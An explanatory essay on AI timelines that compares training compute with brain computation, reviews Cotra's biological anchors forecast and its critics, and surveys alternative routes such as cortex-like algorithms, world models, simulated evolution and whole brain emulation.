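AI developers have gone far beyond this. Google trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or five hundred lifetimes. That was already the largest known training run when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened that September, and it was still the largest on Epoch AI's list a year later. Somebody has probably trained a larger model since, because the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but companies often keep these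 figures secret. On that trend, the largest run of 2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest data centre at the time could do more than 20 such runs a month. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twenty lifetimes of a brain's computing, so the data centre could do more than four hundred lifetimes of computing every month. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027.

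The comparison holds even if Carlsmith's central figure is considerably too low. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a lifetime would come to 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. A lifetime would exceed that training compute only if a machine needed more than 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to match a brain.

If Carlsmith's range is right, a shortage of computing can't be the whole reason AI systems still do worse than people at some things people learn in a lifetime. The reason must also involve how the systems learn, what they learn from, or what a brain already contains at birth. If AI stopped improving at the present scale, the most likely explanation would be that current methods use computing inefficiently, since a child learns some things better with less of it.

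But a newborn's brain already has structure from its genes, which lay out its regions and determine how its connections change with experience. That structure evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the figure of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves out all of that evolution.

### Cotra's forecast

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) to forecast when a developer could first afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computing the training would take with 2020 methods. She then estimated how much computing developers could buy in each later year, counting improvements in method as extra computing.

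She didn't think any single anchor was right, so she divided her confidence among six of them. Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her work gives these central estimates and weights:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a growing child, with an allowance for worse design | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | feedback on each attempt within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
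| Neural network, medium horizon | feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | feedback after as much as 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | a repeat of all the computing done by nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

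The neural network anchors carry most of the weight. They assume that a transformative model would compute about as fast as a brain but would need as many examples as artificial networks do. The calculation is:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the arithmetic the model does in a "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in one second. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times Carlsmith's figure, to allow for less sophisticated designs. N is the number of examples, which rises with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). She expected about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. H is the "effective horizon length", the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

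Suppose the model needs one example per parameter and H is thirty seconds, perhaps enough to judge a reply to a customer. Training then takes 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP. If H is a year, because the skill is more like running a company, the total is a million times larger. Cotra thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

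Cotra's lifetime anchor is ten thousand times the 10²⁴ FLOP calculated above. She raised it partly because engineers' designs often compare badly with nature's. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Scott Alexander passed on a criticism of such comparisons from David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of his blog. Cotra had judged human designs to be roughly 300 times worse than the brain, using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with learning algorithms, so they would have produced nearly the same number in 2000 or 2040, but Cotra treated the result as the state of the art in 2020 and applied later progress on top of it.

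For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that on average each computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Together they would have done about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds (a few hundred million years). Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) checked this in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* and suggested 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP as a better upper bound.

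Other assumptions lead to much larger totals. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, the philosophers Shulman and Bostrom (2012) started from about 10¹⁹ insects and estimated that the world's animals have some 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes a thousand operations a second, so simulating all these neurons for a billion years would take about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP. A realistic model would take over a thousand times more. Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers could avoid much of this computing, because much of natural selection acted on things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and because evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. But they couldn't tell whether this would reduce the total by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. Even 10⁴¹ FLOP is about 200 trillion times the computing used to train Grok 4.

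To forecast when transformative AI would arrive, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. The forecast date is the year in which developers can first afford the required computing. Cotra assigned probabilities to different amounts of required computing, which gave probabilities for different dates. Alexander summarised the result in *Biological Anchors* (2022) as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

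### Do brains and computers spend computing in the same way?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue between himself and several generations of forecasters. The first is Moravec, who expected supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations a second by about 2010 and thought the first human-level AI would come with them, well before affordable robots. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

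Yudkowsky's main objection is that "the resource gets consumed differently". He compares the argument to noting that the brain runs on 20 watts and predicting that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Nobody would accept that prediction, because everyone knows that chips and neurons use electricity in completely different ways. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their FLOP/s seems reasonable only because people know so little about how brains compute.

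One difference Yudkowsky describes is that a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip takes billions of steps a second. The brain can therefore fit only about a hundred sequential steps into the time it takes to recognise a face, and it compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one by doing the parallel jobs in turn, but the reverse is often impossible. He concludes that good enough engineers could build a mind that needs fewer operations than a brain does.

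In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the amount of computing available. But knowledge is rarely lost, so the amount of computing needed should keep falling. This makes the evolution anchor a predictable overestimate, since it is the amount of computing needed to build a mind without any idea how to design one.

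Cotra had allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky doubted that a steady yearly reduction in the computing needed could represent their effect. He argued that if progress worked that way, researchers in 2006 could have matched any AI system of 2021 with about fifty times as much computing. But they were only just learning how to train networks with several layers, and he didn't believe that extra computing would have made up for what they didn't know.

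The objection is convincing against using an anchor as a best guess of how much computing AI will need, but weaker against the claim that some amount would be enough. The brain's power consumption of 20 watts doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive, but it proves that a thinking object can run on that little power. Likewise, if Carlsmith is right, a computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and enough memory could do what a brain does, provided someone found the right program. Yudkowsky agrees with Moravec that AGI must be possible because human brains already solve the problem.

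### What the forecast got right and wrong

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) compared Cotra's forecast with later events. He found that most of her assumptions had held up well. AI had improved mainly because developers used more computing, as she expected, and she came close on the growth of spending and the fall in prices. Even so, he no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 in 2022.

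Cotra's biggest error was underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became three times as efficient each year, according to Epoch AI figures that John Crox used in a 2025 review. She had relied mostly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a simple, well-defined test. Later research found instead that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and faster at the frontier. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model.

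Cotra's assumptions about hardware, spending and algorithms implied combined growth of about 3.6 times a year, while Crox's figures implied 10.7. Growing by a factor of 10¹² takes about 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. Crox put his figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which predicted AGI in 2030.

Alexander found that the choice of anchors mattered surprisingly little. The highest and lowest cancel out, and the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor he considers most plausible, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. He acknowledges that this may have been luck. He also credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner than Cotra did. Yudkowsky had argued that if present methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. As of February 2026, Alexander saw no new paradigm of the kind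 Yudkowsky expected, and thought the existing one had produced results faster than expected.

Five years of threefold annual gains make each operation in 2025 worth about 240 operations in 2020, so Grok 4's training was worth about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2020 standards. That is ten times Cotra's lifetime anchor but only about a thousandth of her short-horizon one. At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, developers would reach the short-horizon anchor by about 2028. If Huang and Brockman were right that AGI arrived in 2026, it probably needed less computing than most of the anchors implied; otherwise, the higher anchors could still be right.

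The episode shows that biological anchors do little to fix a date. Cotra carefully worked out the anchors and was still wrong by a decade or two, mainly because of a trend unrelated to biology. Using the brain to estimate how long a stall would last has the same weakness, because an anchor can suggest that the hardware is good enough but can't be used to predict when researchers will find the missing idea.

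### If evolution could do it, how hard can it be?

There is another way to argue from evolution, which needs no estimate of FLOP. Evolution has no foresight or understanding, yet it produced human intelligence. Engineers have both, so they should be able to do the same, and probably much faster. Moravec and Chalmers have both argued along these lines. Shulman and Bostrom set the reasoning out like this:

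1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. So producing human intelligence was not very hard for evolution.
3. What is not very hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If the task is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably manage it before long.

The third step is an optimistic but reasonable guess. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but that engineers have achieved. The problem is that the second step doesn't follow from the first, though it seems to.

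Suppose that there are 10¹² planets with life, and consider two hypotheses about them. On the easy hypothesis, intelligence evolves on nine planets out of ten. On the hard hypothesis, it takes extraordinary luck and evolves on one planet in 10¹⁰. The number of planets with intelligent inhabitants is then:

- easy: 0.9 × 10¹² = 900 billion
- hard: 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 100

A visitor who landed on one of the 10¹² planets at random and found intelligent life would have excellent evidence for the easy hypothesis, which makes that discovery nine billion times as likely as the hard hypothesis does. But people did not choose the Earth at random. Inhabitants of the 100 lucky planets in the hard case would find that evolution had produced intelligence on their planet, and so would inhabitants of the 900 billion planets in the easy case. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because only planets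 where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask how easily it evolves.

Philosophers disagree about what the inhabitants should conclude. Under one rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist in some chosen group, such as all intelligent beings. Under both hypotheses, everyone in that group lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. The inhabitants' observation is therefore equally likely either way and should not change the odds they give each hypothesis.

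Under the other rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, people should also take their own existence as evidence that many observers exist. If each civilisation has about the same number of people, the easy hypothesis implies nine billion times as many observers as the hard one. Someone who began with even odds should therefore favour the easy hypothesis by nine billion to one.

The rules also give different answers in simpler cases. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, heads is a hundred times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people are after tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the odds are even. Tails starts out a hundred times as likely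 because it creates a hundred times as many people, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms exactly cancels this.

The Self-Indication Assumption would rescue the second step of the evolutionary argument, but it draws very strong conclusions from very little evidence. In Shulman and Bostrom's version of the hard hypothesis, intelligence evolves on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if biologists found evidence that made this a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy hypothesis, someone who follows the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence evolves easily. The assumption also implies that the universe certainly contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as there was any chance of it to begin with. The Self-Sampling Assumption avoids these conclusions, but its answers depend on which group of observers one chooses. Since neither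 assumption is generally accepted, the evolutionary argument needs evidence that counts under both.

### Crows, octopuses and the age of the Earth

Observer selection guarantees only that people will find intelligence in their own ancestry. Shulman compares this with sonar. Humans could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins, so the presence of sonar in some animals here is evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. We would be a hundred times as likely to observe sonar if it appeared on all planets like ours as if it appeared on 1% of them.

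Crows and octopuses provide the same kind of evidence about some parts of intelligence. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system, but octopuses have large brains, good memories and some ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If the step from a worm's nervous system to a brain like these took one-in-10¹⁰ luck, we would expect to see it only once, in our own ancestors. We see it several times, so it very probably did not take that much luck.

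Moravec relied on animals such as octopuses and crows when he wrote that people should have great confidence in building intelligence soon. Their intelligence suggests that evolution can readily turn simple nervous systems into clever animals, but it doesn't show that neurons or human-level intelligence evolve easily. Octopuses, crows and people all inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once. That step could have been extraordinary luck. The ancestor might also have had some hidden feature that made large brains possible later, much as the many kinds of eye all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins.

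Crows and octopuses are intelligent, but neither has invented algebra. Their kind of intelligence may not extend to ours, just as a chess program that beats every human player can't be extended to do physics. Still, that only one species reached the human level isn't strong evidence that the last step is hard. The first species to reach it takes over the planet and leaves little room for a second, so humans would probably be alone whether the step was hard or easy.

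The Earth's age gives some information about this last step. A step is hard if it would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which the planet can support life. The Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years, so people appeared around four-fifths of the way through its habitable period. If intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, and all of them occur within the habitable period, the chance that they are finished in the first four-fifths is 0.8ⁿ. That is 80% for one hard step, 21% for seven and about 1% for twenty. Intelligence therefore probably didn't require dozens of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom infer that, with so few hard steps spread over billions of years, at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

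The timing of evolution on Earth limits how many hard steps there could have been, but not how hard each one was. Robin Hanson compares this to burglars who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, when we hear only about those who succeed. Among the successful burglars, a lock that takes a hundred hours on average opens after about the same wait as one that takes a million years. The dates can even be evidence against intelligence evolving easily. The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves much earlier in the Earth's history.

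The evidence fits the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily once a planet has animals with nervous systems. It also fits the view that neurons, or the step from apes to people, took luck that most planets never have. Neither view is a reason to doubt that machine intelligence is possible, since the human brain works however rarely such brains evolve. But which view is right matters a great deal for anyone who hopes to repeat what evolution did. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰, then 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough for one planet's attempt, but it would take about 10¹⁰ attempts, or 10⁵¹ FLOP, to expect a single success.

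Engineers don't have to start from a lifeless planet or reinvent the neuron before building a network, because they can study the brains that evolution has already produced. The speed of AI progress is better evidence of how hard the remaining work is than the fact that their own ancestors evolved. They could have observed AI failing, but they wouldn't exist to observe anything if their ancestors hadn't evolved.

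## If today's methods stalled, what other routes are there?

If language models stopped improving, researchers could study how the brain learns, devise new learning methods, search for them using simulated evolution, or copy a whole brain in software. People disagree about how much of today's technology a successor would keep.

### How much would a successor share with today's models?

Alexander's family tree of AI suggests that a successor to today's methods would keep most of them. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he notes that even prominent critics of language models think the field went wrong quite late. LeCun thinks the first human-level AI may use deep learning without being a language model, and the psychologist Gary Marcus expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. A successor that branched off in 2017 would still be a many-layered network, and developers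 would still train it through a vast number of small corrections, probably on the same chips.

Alexander estimates the wait for such a step with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. His figures fit this form of it:

chance of waiting more than t further years = T ÷ (T + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. His tree dates deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as that one within a little over five years. He treats these waiting times as upper bounds because far more people work on AI now than in 2010. The rule is crude, since each estimate comes from a single interval and depends on which milestones one counts.

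Alexander expects that if scaling failed, there would be a few months of confusion while companies tested ideas they already had. Five years passed between the first transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and a new method could use today's data centres from the start.

A method closely related to today's could still take a long time to find. Alexander's list has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer networks of 1967 and modern deep learning, which also uses networks with many layers. Slow computers caused much of that delay, and today's computers are far faster. But if today's methods stalled, progress would depend on an idea that thousands of well-equipped researchers had failed to find.

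A shared ancestor is also better evidence of what a system consists of than of how it learns. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, is a deep network like a language model. But AlphaZero started with random moves and improved by playing against itself, while a language model gets most of its ability by imitating human text. Critics who expect a deeper break from today's methods usually think how a system learns matters more than what it consists of. One of them is Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview on the investment firm Sequoia Capital's podcast, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He argues that the world is far more complicated than any machine or simulator, so a machine has to keep correcting its picture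 of the world as it goes.

### Byrnes and the cortex

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, has made the most detailed case for a fundamentally different approach from today's. In 2025 he argued that language models will never become superintelligent, but that an algorithm like the one in the human cortex will. The cortex is the folded outer part of the brain, and it has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Byrnes thinks it starts out more or less random and learns almost everything it knows.

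Byrnes draws his evidence that the underlying method is fairly simple from genetics and history. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of data and also has to describe the rest of the body. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change in the brain's design. Byrnes admits that nobody knows how the cortex does it. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about its layers, and the simulations based on them are toy models. A correct and complete theory would yield a program that could see, talk and run a company.

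Byrnes guesses that a machine of this kind could match a person while running on one gaming GPU. He thinks training it from scratch would take a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. A thousandth of PaLM's training compute is 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A good gaming GPU does around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so training would take about 290 days on one GPU or two weeks on twenty.

That figure is very low. Even at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, a brain does 10²² FLOP by the age of 32, four times as much. If Byrnes is right, either the brain computes less than Carlsmith thought plausible, or the machine would have to learn with less computing than a person uses. But even if his estimate were 100,000 times too low, the training run would still be smaller than Grok 4's, so companies could afford it even if progress stalled at today's scale.

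Byrnes also guesses that once such a system does something impressive that language models can't, reaching superintelligence would take at most thirty person-years of research and two calendar years. Both figures count only from that point, so they don't limit how long a stall could last before somebody makes the discovery.

Byrnes argues that a method this good could remain undiscovered even with so much money at stake. He grants that very profitable inventions rarely go unnoticed for years after they become feasible, but he lists some that did, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which had a million-dollar prize attached and was still open when he wrote. Its proof in November 2026 supports his argument, because it showed that mathematicians had been looking since 1859 for a proof that did exist. But it also counts against his expectation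 that language models would be only ordinary tools, like a search engine, in the search for a new paradigm, because a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may well be able to help find a better learning algorithm.

Some of his critics accept that a better paradigm exists but expect it to arrive gradually. They argue that its first versions would be weak and that developers would combine them with language models. One reason to expect this is that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's method must have been useful when it first appeared. Another commenter replied that people who copy the finished method might not get useful partial versions along the way. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until they add the last piece.

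Other critics doubt that AI researchers have much left to learn from the cortex. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, has written that research on AI models has already uncovered many of its secrets. Researchers have also built several alternatives to the transformer that work quite differently internally but perform about as well, which suggests that scale matters more than design. That may be true among systems that learn by predicting text, but the finding is weaker evidence about systems that learn in some other way.

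### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

Byrnes thinks language models lack continual learning. Developers train a model, freeze its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and release it. The released model can use any text it is given, but it can't store anything new in its weights. Many people in the industry hope to solve this with longer inputs or better note-taking.

*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a model with frozen weights can learn to keep learning by imitating a system that does. In its example, a program learns the Atari game Breakout from its score, improving over a million moves by changing its own weights. A transformer is then trained to predict those moves, and its weights are frozen. The transformer may play as well as the program did, but Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving for another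 ten million moves and discover strategies it never saw. To do that, it would have to reproduce millions of steps of another system's learning using only its temporary activity. Byrnes argues that, in practice, the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run those steps and let the weights change.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to science. Suppose that developers removed every trace of linear algebra from a model's training data, then gave the finished model a linear algebra textbook to read. Byrnes predicts that it could not build on the book, though nobody has tried the experiment. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices, and a model has only a limited number of layers in which to work through such a chain before it produces the next word. A student who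 reads the book over several months can understand page 200 when she reaches it because her brain has changed as she read.

One commenter answered that a model can write notes to itself. Each note goes back in at the first layer, so the chain of reasoning can be as long as the notes. Byrnes replied that the model would find notes about an unfamiliar subject no easier to follow than the textbook. The commenter thought that trial-and-error training could teach a model to write notes it could follow. Byrnes had no proof that this was impossible, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

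His argument is strong against the idea that longer inputs are all that's missing, but much weaker against the present paradigm as a whole, because developers already train models by trial and error as well as by imitation, and they can update the weights after release. In February 2026 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, published a method in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small change to a language model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, since the change is small and adds facts more than new ways of thinking. But if a similar method did work, the missing step would be an addition to language models, much as Alexander expects.

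Byrnes also wrote in March 2026 that mathematicians saw no useful new concepts coming from language models. The proofs that followed that year make his view harder to defend, although a proof can be new without containing a new concept.

### The gap between a child and a language model

People need far less data to learn than language models do, which is the clearest sign that better learning methods exist. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition for small language models, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens (word fragments), or around 12 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

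The comparison flatters the child, who also sees, touches and moves. LeCun estimates in his talks that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, and that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

At four bytes a token, Llama's training text comes to about 6 × 10¹³ bytes, which by this count is half as much data as a small child takes in through sight. However, much of what children see is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still learn to talk, so vision can't explain the whole gap between children and language models.

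Part of the gap between how much text people and language models need to learn language may be quite easy to close. In 2023 Alex Warstadt and colleagues reported that the best entries in the BabyLM competition, trained on at most 100 million words, did better on its tests of grammar and simple understanding than some models trained on trillions of words. The entries couldn't write software or discuss history, which require knowledge as well as grammar.

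If AI stalled because developers had run out of useful text, a method that learned as much from each word as a child does would end the stall without any new data. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which is pursuing research of this general kind. He has said very little about how its method works. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that SSI made a deal with Nvidia in July that would increase its computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said his company had "research that is worthy of scaling up". SSI had raised more than $7 billion by then without releasing a notable model or paper.

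Rumours followed in August. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, collected hints from investors, one of whom said he had access to the most important new model of the year but did not name it. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that an SSI investor expected a launch within days and that unnamed experts believed the model could change its weights while reading a document. That ability would directly address Byrnes's problem, but SSI had confirmed none of this. The large investments show that people who have seen the research find it promising, but they don't let anyone else judge whether it works.

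LeCun has published far more about his approach. He left Meta in late 2025, and his company, AMI Labs, had raised $1.03 billion by June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He wants to build "world models", networks that learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data, so that a machine can predict the results of possible actions before choosing one. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he regards large language models as a dead end.

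His method is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network trained to fill in the hidden part of a video by predicting every pixel wastes most of its effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. In a JEPA, one network turns the visible part of the video into a list of numbers that describes it, and another does the same for the hidden part. A third network predicts the second list from the first. These lists can leave out the leaves and keep the car that is about to turn. The networks could learn to describe every video with the same list, which would make the predictions perfect but useless, so developers have to add something to prevent this.

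Meta tested a version of this, V-JEPA 2, while LeCun was still there. The company trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of robot arm recordings. In June 2025 Meta reported that the system could control arms in laboratories it had never seen, and that it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. The system needed little robot data, but it had already trained on the video, much as a teenager with ten hours of driving practice already has sixteen years of childhood experience.

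Moving objects across a table is also a long way from general intelligence. Tech Times reports that papers by LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported JEPA's training target but also showed that current models are brittle. LeCun has not changed course, and in September he told a computer-vision conference that predicting pixels is the wrong problem, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026). No JEPA system has come close to the mathematical or programming ability of the leading language models, and it isn't clear how one would acquire it without also learning from text.

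Sutton has started a company too. He founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to work on machines that never stop learning. A known obstacle is that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the two-thousandth. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few of the network's least-used units, and this preserved the ability to learn. A network can also forget old skills as it acquires new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sequoia Capital quotes Sutton as saying that related ideas make this "totally curable", but so far he has shown a cure only for the loss of learning ability, and only on small networks.

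### Simulated evolution

Researchers who had run out of ideas could let a computer search for a learning method, and they would not have to understand why the method it found worked. They would write many different learning programs, let each one learn, keep those that learned best, make altered copies of them and repeat the process.

Small searches of this kind have succeeded. In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google began with programs made of basic mathematical operations and let them mutate. The search rediscovered small neural networks and backpropagation, the standard method for correcting a network's weights. The programs only had to sort small images into two classes, so each test took a tiny fraction of a second.

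The computing required grows quickly as the task gets more ambitious, because each candidate program has to learn before anyone can score it. If each candidate needed one human lifetime of computing, or 10²⁴ FLOP, a million candidates would take 10³⁰ FLOP, about two thousand times Grok 4's training run. A million is also very few. Byrnes points out that even ambitious searches for learning algorithms choose among options that about 100 bits can describe, while the code of a real learning program contains far more information. Developers could save computing by scoring candidates on short, easy tasks, but they would then select programs that are good at those tasks.

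Repeating blind evolution in full is a last resort because it might take 10⁴¹ FLOP. Even if the largest training run kept growing fivefold every year, it would not reach that size until the mid-2040s, and the growth would become unaffordable long before then.

Evolution guided by a language model takes much less computation. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test decides which versions survive. It found a way to multiply certain small matrices in fewer steps than the best earlier method. It also improved a piece of code, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Researchers could still use existing models in this way after a stall. However, the approach needs a quick automatic test, and nobody has one that measures whether a program learns as well as a person.

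### Copying a brain

Like simulated evolution, whole brain emulation might succeed without anyone discovering how intelligence works, much as a person can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. In outline, engineers would have to:

1. scan a preserved brain by cutting it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photographing each with an electron microscope;
2. map it by tracing every neuron through the slices and finding every synapse, which produces a wiring diagram called a connectome;
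3. model it by choosing equations for the neurons and synapses, and adjusting them until the model's activity matches recordings from living brains;
4. run the model on a computer, connected to a real or simulated body.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulating a brain from simulating what a person says. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain whatever stored that memory.

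Brain mapping has advanced the most. In October 2024 an international team, FlyWire, published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a very simple model of the whole brain. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to eat. The wiring alone was enough to reproduce that circuit, although the model leaves out hormones, learning and much else.

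The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue, published by the MICrONS project in April 2025, covers about one cubic millimetre, roughly a five-hundredth of the brain. It contains more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Before preserving the tissue, the researchers recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so the map is part of one of the few data sets that show both the wiring and the activity of the same neurons.

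Running a brain model is easier than building an accurate one. The Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a simulation of the mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, that ran on a Japanese supercomputer. For larger brains, Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware limits. Storing one four-byte number for each synapse in a human brain would take 400 to 4,000 terabytes, the memory of 5,000 to 50,000 H100 chips. The largest AI data centres have more memory than that, and neuromorphic chips might eventually run such a simulation with less power.

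### What a brain map would cost

The first complete connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, cost about $16,500 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost for recent maps of young zebrafish at about $100, and a summary of their work, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), shows it heading towards $1 by 2030. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives a rough idea of what this means:

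| Brain | Neurons | At $100 per neuron | At $1 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $14 million | $140,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion |

The $7 billion for a mouse agrees with an independent estimate. In 2023 the research charity Wellcome published *Scaling connectomics*, a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the plan estimated $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing errors. Almost all the cost is human labour, so better AI could reduce it enormously. That seems possible even if today's methods stalled, since existing models could take over some of the work.

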